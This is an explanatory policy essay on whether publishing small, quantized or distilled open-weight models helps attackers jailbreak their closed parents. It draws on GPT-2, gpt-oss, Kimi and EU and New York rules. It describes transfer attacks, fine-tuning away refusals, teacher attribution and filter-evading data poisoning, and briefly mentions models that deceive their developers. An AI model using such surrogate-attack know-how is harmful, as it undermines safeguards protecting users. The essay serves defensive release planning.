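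By November, OpenAI saw less reason to withhold the largest model. The last increase in size had raised the credibility score by only 0.19, compared with 0.65 for the increase before it. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Withholding the model also offered less and less protection. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other organizations released larger models in the following months.

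Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could not work once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published a small version, because determined people could reproduce the larger versions. The early releases may therefore have made withholding the largest model less useful, by helping others build their own.

OpenAI did not report testing whether the small models helped attackers against the larger ones. There was little to test in 2019, because GPT-2 was a raw text predictor with no refusals to get past, and the public could not query the sizes OpenAI was withholding. In May of that year, OpenAI even published text samples from all four models so that people could learn to detect machine writing. Today, someone could use such samples to distill a withheld model.

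In one experiment, OpenAI tested whether a defense transfers between model sizes. It trained programs to recognize text from one size of GPT-2, then tried them on text from the other sizes. Programs trained on a larger model's text also worked well on a smaller model's, but those trained on a smaller model's text did worse on a larger model's. This is a problem for any plan to learn from the small model first, because a defense that works on the small model may be weaker against the large one.

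### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its closed models were already trained to refuse harmful requests and had paying customers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company estimated the harm the release could do. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time might.

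The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% and could leave its general abilities intact. For biology, the team then trained the model with expert data and a web browser. For hacking, it used 264 challenges from security competitions.

The team compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests but scored lower on the others and on the hacking challenges. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

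Other open models came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the team concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. The comparison probably overstated the added risk, because the team had not fine-tuned the other open models and may have underestimated them.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If ten releases each raise the best score among open models by two points, the total increase is 20 points, even though each developer can truthfully say its own release added little.

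### How other developers decided in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used a similar comparison for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the main question was whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. It also considered whether the models' image and audio support or ease of customization would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

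Thinking Machines also proposes releasing models in stages. It might begin with monitored access through its own servers, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and widen access only when the evidence supports it. Unlike OpenAI's plan for GPT-2, this approach stages access to a single model, so the developer doesn't have to publish a smaller related model that attackers could use as a surrogate while the main one is still closed. But such a plan can fail if the weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later.

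Moonshot also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services first, in October 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the open-weight Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows basic training on text.

Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking during this training, although nobody had intended to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training and removed that material from both. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. For comparison, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and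 says it cut its hacking skills*, reports 33.3% for the original K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek.

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.2-point improvement over K3. But it moved Kimi from 4.8 points above DeepSeek's model to 4.7 points below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. OpenAI had seen even less effect from the milder step of roughly halving the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training. The model still did about as well in biology as the closed o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

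### Did these developers test the effect on closed models?

None of the tests these developers describe shows whether attacks found on the open model work on a closed relative. Thinking Machines lists three kinds of test, all on the Inkling models themselves. Both are open, so the company may have had no closed relative to protect. Maier's account of Moonshot's precautions covers only Kimi's own hacking ability.

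OpenAI came closest when it tried known jailbreaks on gpt-oss and on the closed o4-mini, and it reports that the models resisted them about equally well. But similar averages don't show whether the same jailbreaks worked on both. Suppose 10 out of 100 jailbreaks work on each model. If they are the same 10, an attacker can use gpt-oss to find every jailbreak in the collection that works on o4-mini. If the models fail independently, only about one jailbreak will work on both. OpenAI could check the overlap using results it presumably already has, but this wouldn't show how well new jailbreaks transfer.

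OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its fine-tuning tests, and they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI declined a recommendation to measure what an attacker could achieve by using an open model wherever a closed one refused. It replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless questions it used as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so it would learn little from the test. The test also wouldn't have shown whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to the other, because it would have measured how the two work together.

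For about 12 days, anyone could query Moonshot's K3.1 Pro but not download it, while K3, the model it was built from, was already public. An attacker could have searched K3 for jailbreaks and tried them on K3.1 Pro. Researchers can now download both models, which gives them an unusual chance to measure how well those jailbreaks would have transferred. K3 is an older model rather than a compressed one, but the result would help any developer that publishes an old model and sells access to an improved one.

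### The case for releasing the small model

Attackers already have capable open models to practice on. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. The table shows the gap between that date and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind the closed frontier |
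|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By December 3, 2026, the best open model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a somewhat longer average gap of about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

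These figures are a good argument that a small model adds little danger by itself. A model compressed to run on a phone is usually much weaker than Kimi, so someone who wants a capable model without refusals would start from Kimi.

They are a weaker argument about the closed parent, because a model can be as capable as the parent and still be a poor guide to what the parent will refuse. For example, attacks from Llama 3.1 70B worked less well on gpt-oss-120b than attacks from the much smaller gpt-oss-20b.

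Some open models may also have been distilled from closed ones without the developer's approval. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, attackers can already download a model partly distilled from Fable, even though Anthropic never published one. A developer in that position would gain less by withholding its own small model.

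Another reason to publish is that outside researchers can find flaws and help repair them. Solaiman and colleagues describe a team that fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write convincing fake product reviews, then detected the reviews with up to 97% accuracy. But developers can sometimes get this help without publishing weights. OpenAI's partners studied larger versions of GPT-2 before their release, and Carlini and colleagues found a leak in commercial services by querying them, and OpenAI and Google then addressed it.

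Research on the small model makes the closed parent safer only if the findings also apply to the parent and the developer acts on them before attackers do. An unpublished flaw helps whoever finds it first, and attackers have no reason to report the flaws they find.

### The case against

The developer can't take the small model back. If it later turns out to be an excellent surrogate, people will already have copies. The UK AI Security Institute describes the hacking abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

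After release, a developer can reduce the risk to a closed parent more easily than the risk that people will misuse the small model itself. The developer still controls the parent, so it can retrain the parent's refusals, improve its classifiers or withdraw it. These measures cost money and may make the parent refuse more harmless requests. The developer has no comparable way to remove a dangerous ability from a small model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

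The likely advantage of a related surrogate over an unrelated one, 0 to about 20 percentage points per attempt, is another reason for caution.

Releasing a small model can also expose the models that later replace its parent. Companies often build several models from one base, as Moonshot did when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, so a small model compressed from the first is also related to the rest. Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts worked across fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, which suggests that weaknesses can survive this kind of further training, though ordinary text jailbreaks may behave differently.

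How long attackers keep their advantage depends on how much each new round of training changes the model. Suppose attacks from the small model succeed 24% of the time on the first parent, and each new parent halves this rate. After two new parents the rate is 6%, the same as for the unrelated Llama model in the earlier tests, and the small model no longer gives attackers an advantage. If each new parent reduced the rate by only a tenth, it would take 14 new parents to get below 6%. The developer can shorten this period by starting from a new base model, but not if it reuses the data and safety training that caused the shared weaknesses.

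### What a developer can change

**Releasing a small model is safer if it was trained separately.** A model trained from its own random starting weights cannot leak the larger model's weights. It should also be a poor stand-in for the larger model when developing attacks that depend on the larger model's internal numbers.

Separate training may do much less against text jailbreaks, as their transfer between the two gpt-oss models suggests. A small model trained without a teacher also did noticeably worse in Google's comparison, so a developer would be giving up quality for an uncertain gain in safety.

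The developer could use different examples and methods to teach the small model to refuse than it used for the parent. The two models might then have different weak points, so a jailbreak found on one would reveal less about the other.

The evidence for this is indirect. The failed attempt to teach o1-mini's refusals to open models shows that safety training can give a student model weaknesses its teacher lacks. But Angell and colleagues' student models learned from their own refusals, not the teacher's, and distillation still made jailbreaks transfer more successfully. Training a small model on refusals that differ from the larger model's may therefore reduce transfer without preventing it.

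OpenAI used its latest safety methods and datasets for gpt-oss, which probably protected people who download the model better than a deliberately different method would have. This protection helps ordinary users, who will not retrain the model, but does little against a determined attacker who can remove the refusals. A developer could reasonably still use its best methods on the small model and change only the training examples, so that downloaders don't get weaker refusals.

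The developer could delay the release until it has searched the small model for jailbreaks, tried them on the parent, and retrained the parent. Outside researchers could help under agreements like those for GPT-2.

Suppose researchers need 20 days to find a flaw that the small model shares with its parent, the developer needs 15 more to repair the parent, and attackers need 25 days from publication to find the same flaw. If everyone gets the small model on the same day, the parent is exposed from day 25 to day 35. If researchers get it 30 days early, the developer finishes the repair five days after publication, 20 days before attackers find the flaw.

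Real searches are less predictable, and attackers may find flaws that the researchers missed. A delay also hurts the people who would have used the model, and it may end early if someone leaks the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks to years, so a delay of a few days would probably leave time for little beyond the developer's own checks.

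A developer can also release the small model while outsiders still can't access the parent, then repair the parent before its launch, though attackers may save their best jailbreaks for launch day. This order makes sense only if the developer plans another round of safety training and testing for the parent. If the parent's safety training is already finished, the early release mainly gives attackers more time to prepare.

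The developer could run a **transfer test**, measuring how often attacks found on the small model work on the parent and comparing this with the best alternatives open to an attacker. This is the only one of the four options that shows whether a particular release has a problem. The experiments on gpt-oss suggest that a large effect would be easy to notice, since the estimated family effect was at least 16 percentage points with apparently only 50 requests.

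A good result from a small test is less reassuring. If the true success rate is p and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is

chance of no successes = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true success rate is 5.8%, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is about 5%. So a test in which all 50 attempts fail cannot confidently rule out success rates below 5.8%, and an attacker with that rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If 300 attempts all fail, the limit falls to about 1%, and the attacker's chance of succeeding in 20 attempts falls to at most 18%. The developer should also test with the parent's external safeguards switched off, because a low rate that depends entirely on a classifier could rise quickly if someone finds a way past it.

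### Quantized copies

None of these options makes it safe to publish a plain quantized copy of a model that has to stay closed, because the copy is nearly the same model as its parent. A transfer test would measure only the less important danger, that attacks developed on the copy also work on the parent, and an attacker who downloads the copy could undo any change to its safety training.

A developer should publish the copy only if it would also be willing to publish the parent. To decide, it could fine-tune the parent as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and check whether the result is much more dangerous than existing open models. Waiting can also help, because other developers may publish equally capable models in the meantime. At the current pace that could take three to seven months, but their release would not make a dangerous ability harmless.

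If the parent fails this check, the developer can distill a smaller, less capable student instead. A heavily pruned and retrained copy falls between the two. It may share more weaknesses with the parent than a distilled student does, so the developer should test it at least as carefully.

### Distilled students

All four options can apply to a distilled student, although training it separately would mean giving up distillation. A reasonable compromise is to use the teacher's probabilities in the first stage of training, as Meta did with Maverick, and then use separate examples to teach the student to refuse. The student would keep most of the benefit of a strong teacher without directly copying its refusals. This should make jailbreaks less likely to transfer between the two models, but it needs testing, because a student can pick up some of its teacher's behavior from data unrelated to refusals.

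The transfer test matters more for student models than for other variants, because a developer can't tell from existing experiments whether its own student would help an attacker a lot or hardly at all.

Withholding the student may achieve little if attackers can query the parent and train their own student. They can't do this if the parent is available only inside the company, but in that case releasing the official student also does little harm as a surrogate. The developer should still run the transfer test before it opens the parent to customers or lets it read untrusted text.

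### Sibling models

A sibling is usually the safest of the three to publish, because its known overlap with the closed model is limited to data, tokenizer and training methods. Using a different tokenizer would hinder a few specialized attacks, but text jailbreaks work across tokenizers. Using different examples for safety training is more likely to help, though how much is unknown.

Attacks from gpt-oss were no more effective against its sibling GPT-5 than against the unrelated Gemini 3 Flash. This is moderately reassuring, but the test was too small to rule out that such attacks work moderately better on siblings.

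Releasing a small model that adds little danger by itself seems reasonable after a transfer test if the closed model has working classifiers for the most dangerous subjects. If the test finds that the small model gives attackers a large advantage, the developer can retrain the closed model against the attacks that worked and test it again with new ones. The developer should also repeat the test for each later closed model that reuses the same data or safety training, since attackers will still have the small model.

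## What should laboratories disclose about where a small model came from?

A developer that publishes a small model should normally name any other model used to train it and say exactly which version it tested. The developer has better reasons to withhold the examples it used to teach refusals, because they would help attackers more than those details would and are harder for outsiders to work out.

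Disclosure helps people who use the small model. A student can pick up unwanted traits from its teacher, sometimes through data that looks harmless, so a company building a product on the student needs to know which teacher's flaws to look for. If someone later finds a backdoor in the teacher, everyone running the student would know to check for it too. Disclosure would also help researchers, who can't measure how well attacks transfer from an official student to its closed teacher until a developer confirms that the two are related.

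The same information tells an attacker which model to practice on.

### How much could secrecy protect the parent?

Suppose an attacker can choose from four open models, one of which is secretly related to the closed target. Attacks from the related model work 24% of the time and attacks from the others 6%, as they did against gpt-oss-120b. With five independent attacks, an attacker who knows which model is related has a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 43% for an attacker who picks a model at random each time.

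With these numbers, secrecy would be worth having only while the attacker can't identify the related model. Usually the attacker can make a good guess, because both models carry the same company's name. The tokenizer is another clue, and it has to be included in the download because the model won't run without it. Finke used the vocabulary that gpt-oss shares with GPT-5 to learn about GPT-5's training data.

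An attacker could also identify a small model's teacher by comparing the two models' writing. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) presents a method called SCOUT that needs only text from the student and from each candidate teacher. It builds a profile of the sentence patterns that recur in each candidate's answers, then checks which profile the student's answers fit best. In the main test, SCOUT picked the documented teacher every time for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that other groups had then trained further.

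When the student's weights are public, an investigator can use its probabilities as well. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with an earlier version of the same model, from before the suspected distillation. In simplified form, each candidate teacher gets a score:

score = average of (log P_student(answer) − log P_earlier(answer))

The average covers a set of answers written by that candidate. Suppose candidate A's answers have an average log probability per token of −0.8 under the student and −1.3 under the earlier version, so A scores 0.5. Candidate B's answers average −0.6 and −0.7, so B scores 0.1. B's answers are more probable under the student, but they were also more probable before the training. The log probability of A's answers rose much more, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

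This method suits an attacker who wants to identify the closed teacher of an open student, because the attacker can get the student's probabilities from the downloaded model and has to pay only for queries to the teacher. The method consistently found the true teacher in tests, but those tests covered only a single teacher used in the last stage of training. It is also unclear which model the method would identify if one model wrote the training answers and another rewrote them.

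Other methods are less useful to attackers. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a candidate teacher gives unusually high scores to text that the suspected student wrote, with unrelated models for comparison. An outsider can't run this test if the teacher's service hides its scores, but the company that owns the teacher can, and might use it to catch unauthorized copying. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) also relies on the teacher's probabilities and claims only to identify the true teacher "to some extent".

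Much of this evidence comes from students of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning that may give its students an unusually recognizable style. SCOUT also chose from a pool of candidates that included the right one, which a real investigator might not have thought of. It isn't clear that these methods can tell a student from a sibling that trained on similar data, although an attacker looking for a good surrogate might not care.

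Keeping a small model's parent secret works best when outsiders can't query the parent, because all of these methods need the parent's answers or probabilities. But a jailbreak is also of little use against a parent that outsiders can't query, so secrecy protects little until the company launches the parent.

### Weights, data, code and documentation

Developers can disclose much more about a model than the identity of its teacher. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) review the effects of publishing a model's weights, training data and pipeline, which includes the code and documentation. They conclude that the analogy with open-source software mostly fails for language models. People often use this analogy to defend openness, because many readers can find and fix bugs in open-source code.

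Weights are the most dangerous part to publish. Attacks that use them can outperform the best attacks that don't, and cheap fine-tuning removes refusals. Some attacks also transfer to other models, even unrelated ones, so researchers warn that publishing one model's weights may make all models less safe. The main benefit of publishing weights is research, since much of what people know about the weaknesses of closed models came from studying open ones. People who run a model themselves can also be sure they are using the one they tested, whereas a hosted service could replace its model without telling them.

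Attackers can use open training data to find gaps in a model's safety training. Jailbreaks tend to work better in languages that a model knows moderately well but that appear rarely in its safety examples, and an attacker with the data can identify these languages without trying them one by one. If a closed parent model learned to refuse from the same examples as its published variant, it probably has the same gaps, which is a good reason to keep shared safety data private. A developer can also narrow the gaps by adding safety examples in more languages.

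Open data lets users check whether the developer trained the model on the questions in a benchmark. It is much less help in finding hidden backdoors, because a few poisoned documents can be enough to create one, and nobody can inspect a modern training set closely enough to find those documents. Publishing data makes lawsuits over copyright and personal information easier to bring, and some developers have responded by publishing less of it.

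Publishing code lets outsiders check it for malware, which some models on Hugging Face have had in their loading scripts. But the code may include the filter that removes harmful text before training. Attackers who want to poison a model by planting text on websites that developers are likely to collect could then write text that gets past the filter. The closed parent is also at risk if it uses the same filter. OpenAI disclosed that gpt-oss and GPT-4o share filters but did not release the filters for attackers to test their text against.

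Zingg and colleagues don't identify a danger specific to documentation. Its benefit is accountability, since a good record shows who supplied a faulty component and helps people respond faster. However, outsiders mostly have to take the record on trust, because retraining a large model to check it would cost too much and a second run would produce different weights anyway.

The record can also have gaps. OLMo 2 belongs to a fully open family of models, but its developers fine-tuned it on answers from the closed GPT-4o, according to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. OLMo 2's users can read those answers but can't examine the model that produced them.

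A plain quantized copy should be easier to verify than a distilled student. Rounding the same weights in the same way gives the same result, so a regulator with access to the parent could repeat the process and compare the two files bit by bit. For a distilled student, tracing methods are one of the few independent checks on what the developer said about its origin.

Zingg and colleagues judge that openness currently favors attackers, mainly because developers have no easy and reliable way to repair a language model, and vulnerable copies stay in circulation after a repair. This argument is strong for the published variant but weaker for its closed parent, which the developer can still withdraw or repair.

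### What developers say now

Developers differ widely in how much they reveal about a small model's origins.

| Released model | What the developer disclosed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron-8B-Base (NVIDIA) | Pruned from Nemotron-4 15B | Whether NVIDIA ever officially published the parent |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Maverick distilled from Behemoth | Whether Scout was too |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | Unnamed larger models supplied probabilities and example answers | Whether one of them was a Gemini model |
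| Gemma 4 (Google) | Same tokenizer as Gemini | Whether it had a teacher |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Tokenizer, data filters and training methods shared with closed models | Whether a closed model wrote any of its training answers |

NVIDIA and Meta named the parent model, which is the most useful fact for anyone who wants to test whether attacks transfer. Google and OpenAI did not disclose the source of the answers that the small model learned from, and that source matters more for jailbreaks than the tokenizer does.

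Users also need to know whether the safety results apply to the file they download. They probably do for gpt-oss, because most of the models' weights were already in the released format when OpenAI trained them to refuse, so no later rounding could have changed those refusals. OpenAI's fine-tuning tests also show what someone with harmful intent could turn the download into.

A developer that offers a model in several formats, as Google does with Gemma 4, should report results for each one. Someone who read only the 16-bit result for Qwen3-1.7B, for example, would have the wrong idea of how often the 4-bit copy refuses. Testing refusals again after each conversion takes little compute compared with training, and a developer could put the results in one extra column of a table.

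In a good model card, a laboratory would name the teacher model, say at which stage of training it was used, and give refusal results for every released format. The laboratory would also state whether it trained a closed model to refuse using the same examples. This last disclosure would help attackers slightly, but they could learn about as much by trying a few attacks.

The safety examples, the filters and any successful attacks from a transfer test should go only to regulators and vetted researchers. If the student trained on its parent's hidden reasoning, that fact should also go only to them. It is harder to decide who should see the result of a transfer test, because a high success rate would show attackers that the small model is a useful surrogate for the parent. The developer could give the result to regulators immediately and publish it after retraining the parent.

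### The European Union's code of practice

European regulators can already ask for some of this information. Providers of general-purpose AI models must document them and publish summaries of their training content, and the EU's AI Office began enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

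The rules on related models are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

An earlier draft had a category called "safely derived models". METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, explained the idea in a sample safety policy. If a company made minor changes to a model it had already assessed, and the reasons for thinking the original safe clearly still applied, it could skip some or all of the assessment of the new version. In its March 2025 *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work.

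The final Code, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, has "similarly safe or safer models" instead, and METR (2025) changed its template to match. Under the new definition, neither model has to derive from the other. A company compares its new model with a "safe reference model", normally one that has passed a full assessment. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

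- The company doesn't foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies faces fewer requirements. For example, the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to it or, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, publish summaries of its safety reports.

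These provisions deal with risk that passes from parent to variant. Suppose a company distills a small student from a flagship that has passed its assessment. The student could qualify by scoring lower on the tests. If the flagship later stops counting as safe, the company has six months to find another reference model or assess the student in full. An open-weight student might not qualify, because it lacks the flagship's classifiers and so has different safeguards.

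The provisions don't address the risk a variant creates for its parent. A student model could meet all three conditions and still be an excellent surrogate for developing attacks on the parent, because the comparison covers only what the student itself might do.

Other parts of the Code could cover that danger if regulators applied them that way. A company's safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks, and the company has to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would make its case for a model's safety fail. It could list the discovery of attacks that transfer from an open variant as one of those conditions. The company must also reconsider its assessment after a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", but the Code defines similarity by abilities, tendencies and the ways people can use a model. A quantized copy would probably count as similar to its parent, but a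 much weaker student probably wouldn't.

The Code requires a company to tell the regulator, the AI Office, how it has used a model, including to develop other models. That seems to cover using a flagship model to teach a smaller one, so the regulator could learn of the relationship even if the company never told the public.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators at first included distilled models in their law on frontier AI, then removed them. The original bill on the New York State Senate website defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one made from such a model by knowledge distillation. A later version covered distilled models only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

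Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause.

The final text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier model by computing power alone, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. This wording may treat pruning and distillation differently. Suppose a parent model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the developer prunes it and retrains the result with another 10²⁴, the total is 2.01 × 10²⁶, and the pruned copy appears to be a frontier model. If the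 developer instead trains a separate student model with 10²⁴ operations, the student is far below the threshold, however much it learned from the parent. No court has settled this reading, and a developer might argue that a pruned model is a new one.

The deleted clause would have addressed risk passing from parent to variant by applying the same duties to a student model that had inherited a frontier model's dangerous abilities. The final law applies those duties only to variants that count as frontier models themselves. It has no provision on risk passing from variant to parent, but it does require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their frontier models in general. Those risks could include attacks on a frontier model that were prepared on a small one.

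The law also does not require a developer to name a teacher model. The basic report for a new frontier model must cover matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Any developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe and justify the removal as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule would suit lineage, because it would let a company withhold its safety examples from the public without hiding that they exist.

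### Reporting a flaw that two models may share

Researchers who find a jailbreak on an open variant should first report it privately to the developer if the variant has a closed parent. Delaying publication does little to protect copies of the variant that people have already downloaded, but it gives the developer time to fix the parent.

The report should identify the exact file and its precision, because some jailbreaks work only on a rounded copy, and give the jailbreak's success rate over repeated attempts. The developer, rather than the finder, should then test the jailbreak on the parent with the external safeguards on and off, because someone who sends harmful requests to a hosted model may lose their account. If the jailbreak fails on the parent even without safeguards, the finder can publish immediately.

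Companies that follow the EU's Code must give independent evaluators access to their most capable models and publish a procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The procedure usefully limits any delay in publication to 30 business days (about six weeks) after the company learns of a finding, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. The company also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

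These protections are for evaluators with arranged access. A hobbyist who downloads a small model and finds a jailbreak doesn't clearly qualify, although many flaws in open variants are likely to be found this way. The Code mentions bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels only as examples of how a company might monitor its models. A developer could close the gap by stating in its reporting policy that it accepts findings on its open-weight models, tests them on closed relatives, and applies the same time limit.

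New York's law wouldn't require a developer to tell the state about most jailbreaks that work on both the small model and the larger one. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. But apart from one category for models that deceive their own developers, an incident counts only if it has already caused harm, so a jailbreak that nobody has misused yet doesn't count.

If several companies have distilled models from the same teacher, a jailbreak found on one model might also work on the others. The person who finds it can tell which companies to warn only if those companies have named the teacher.
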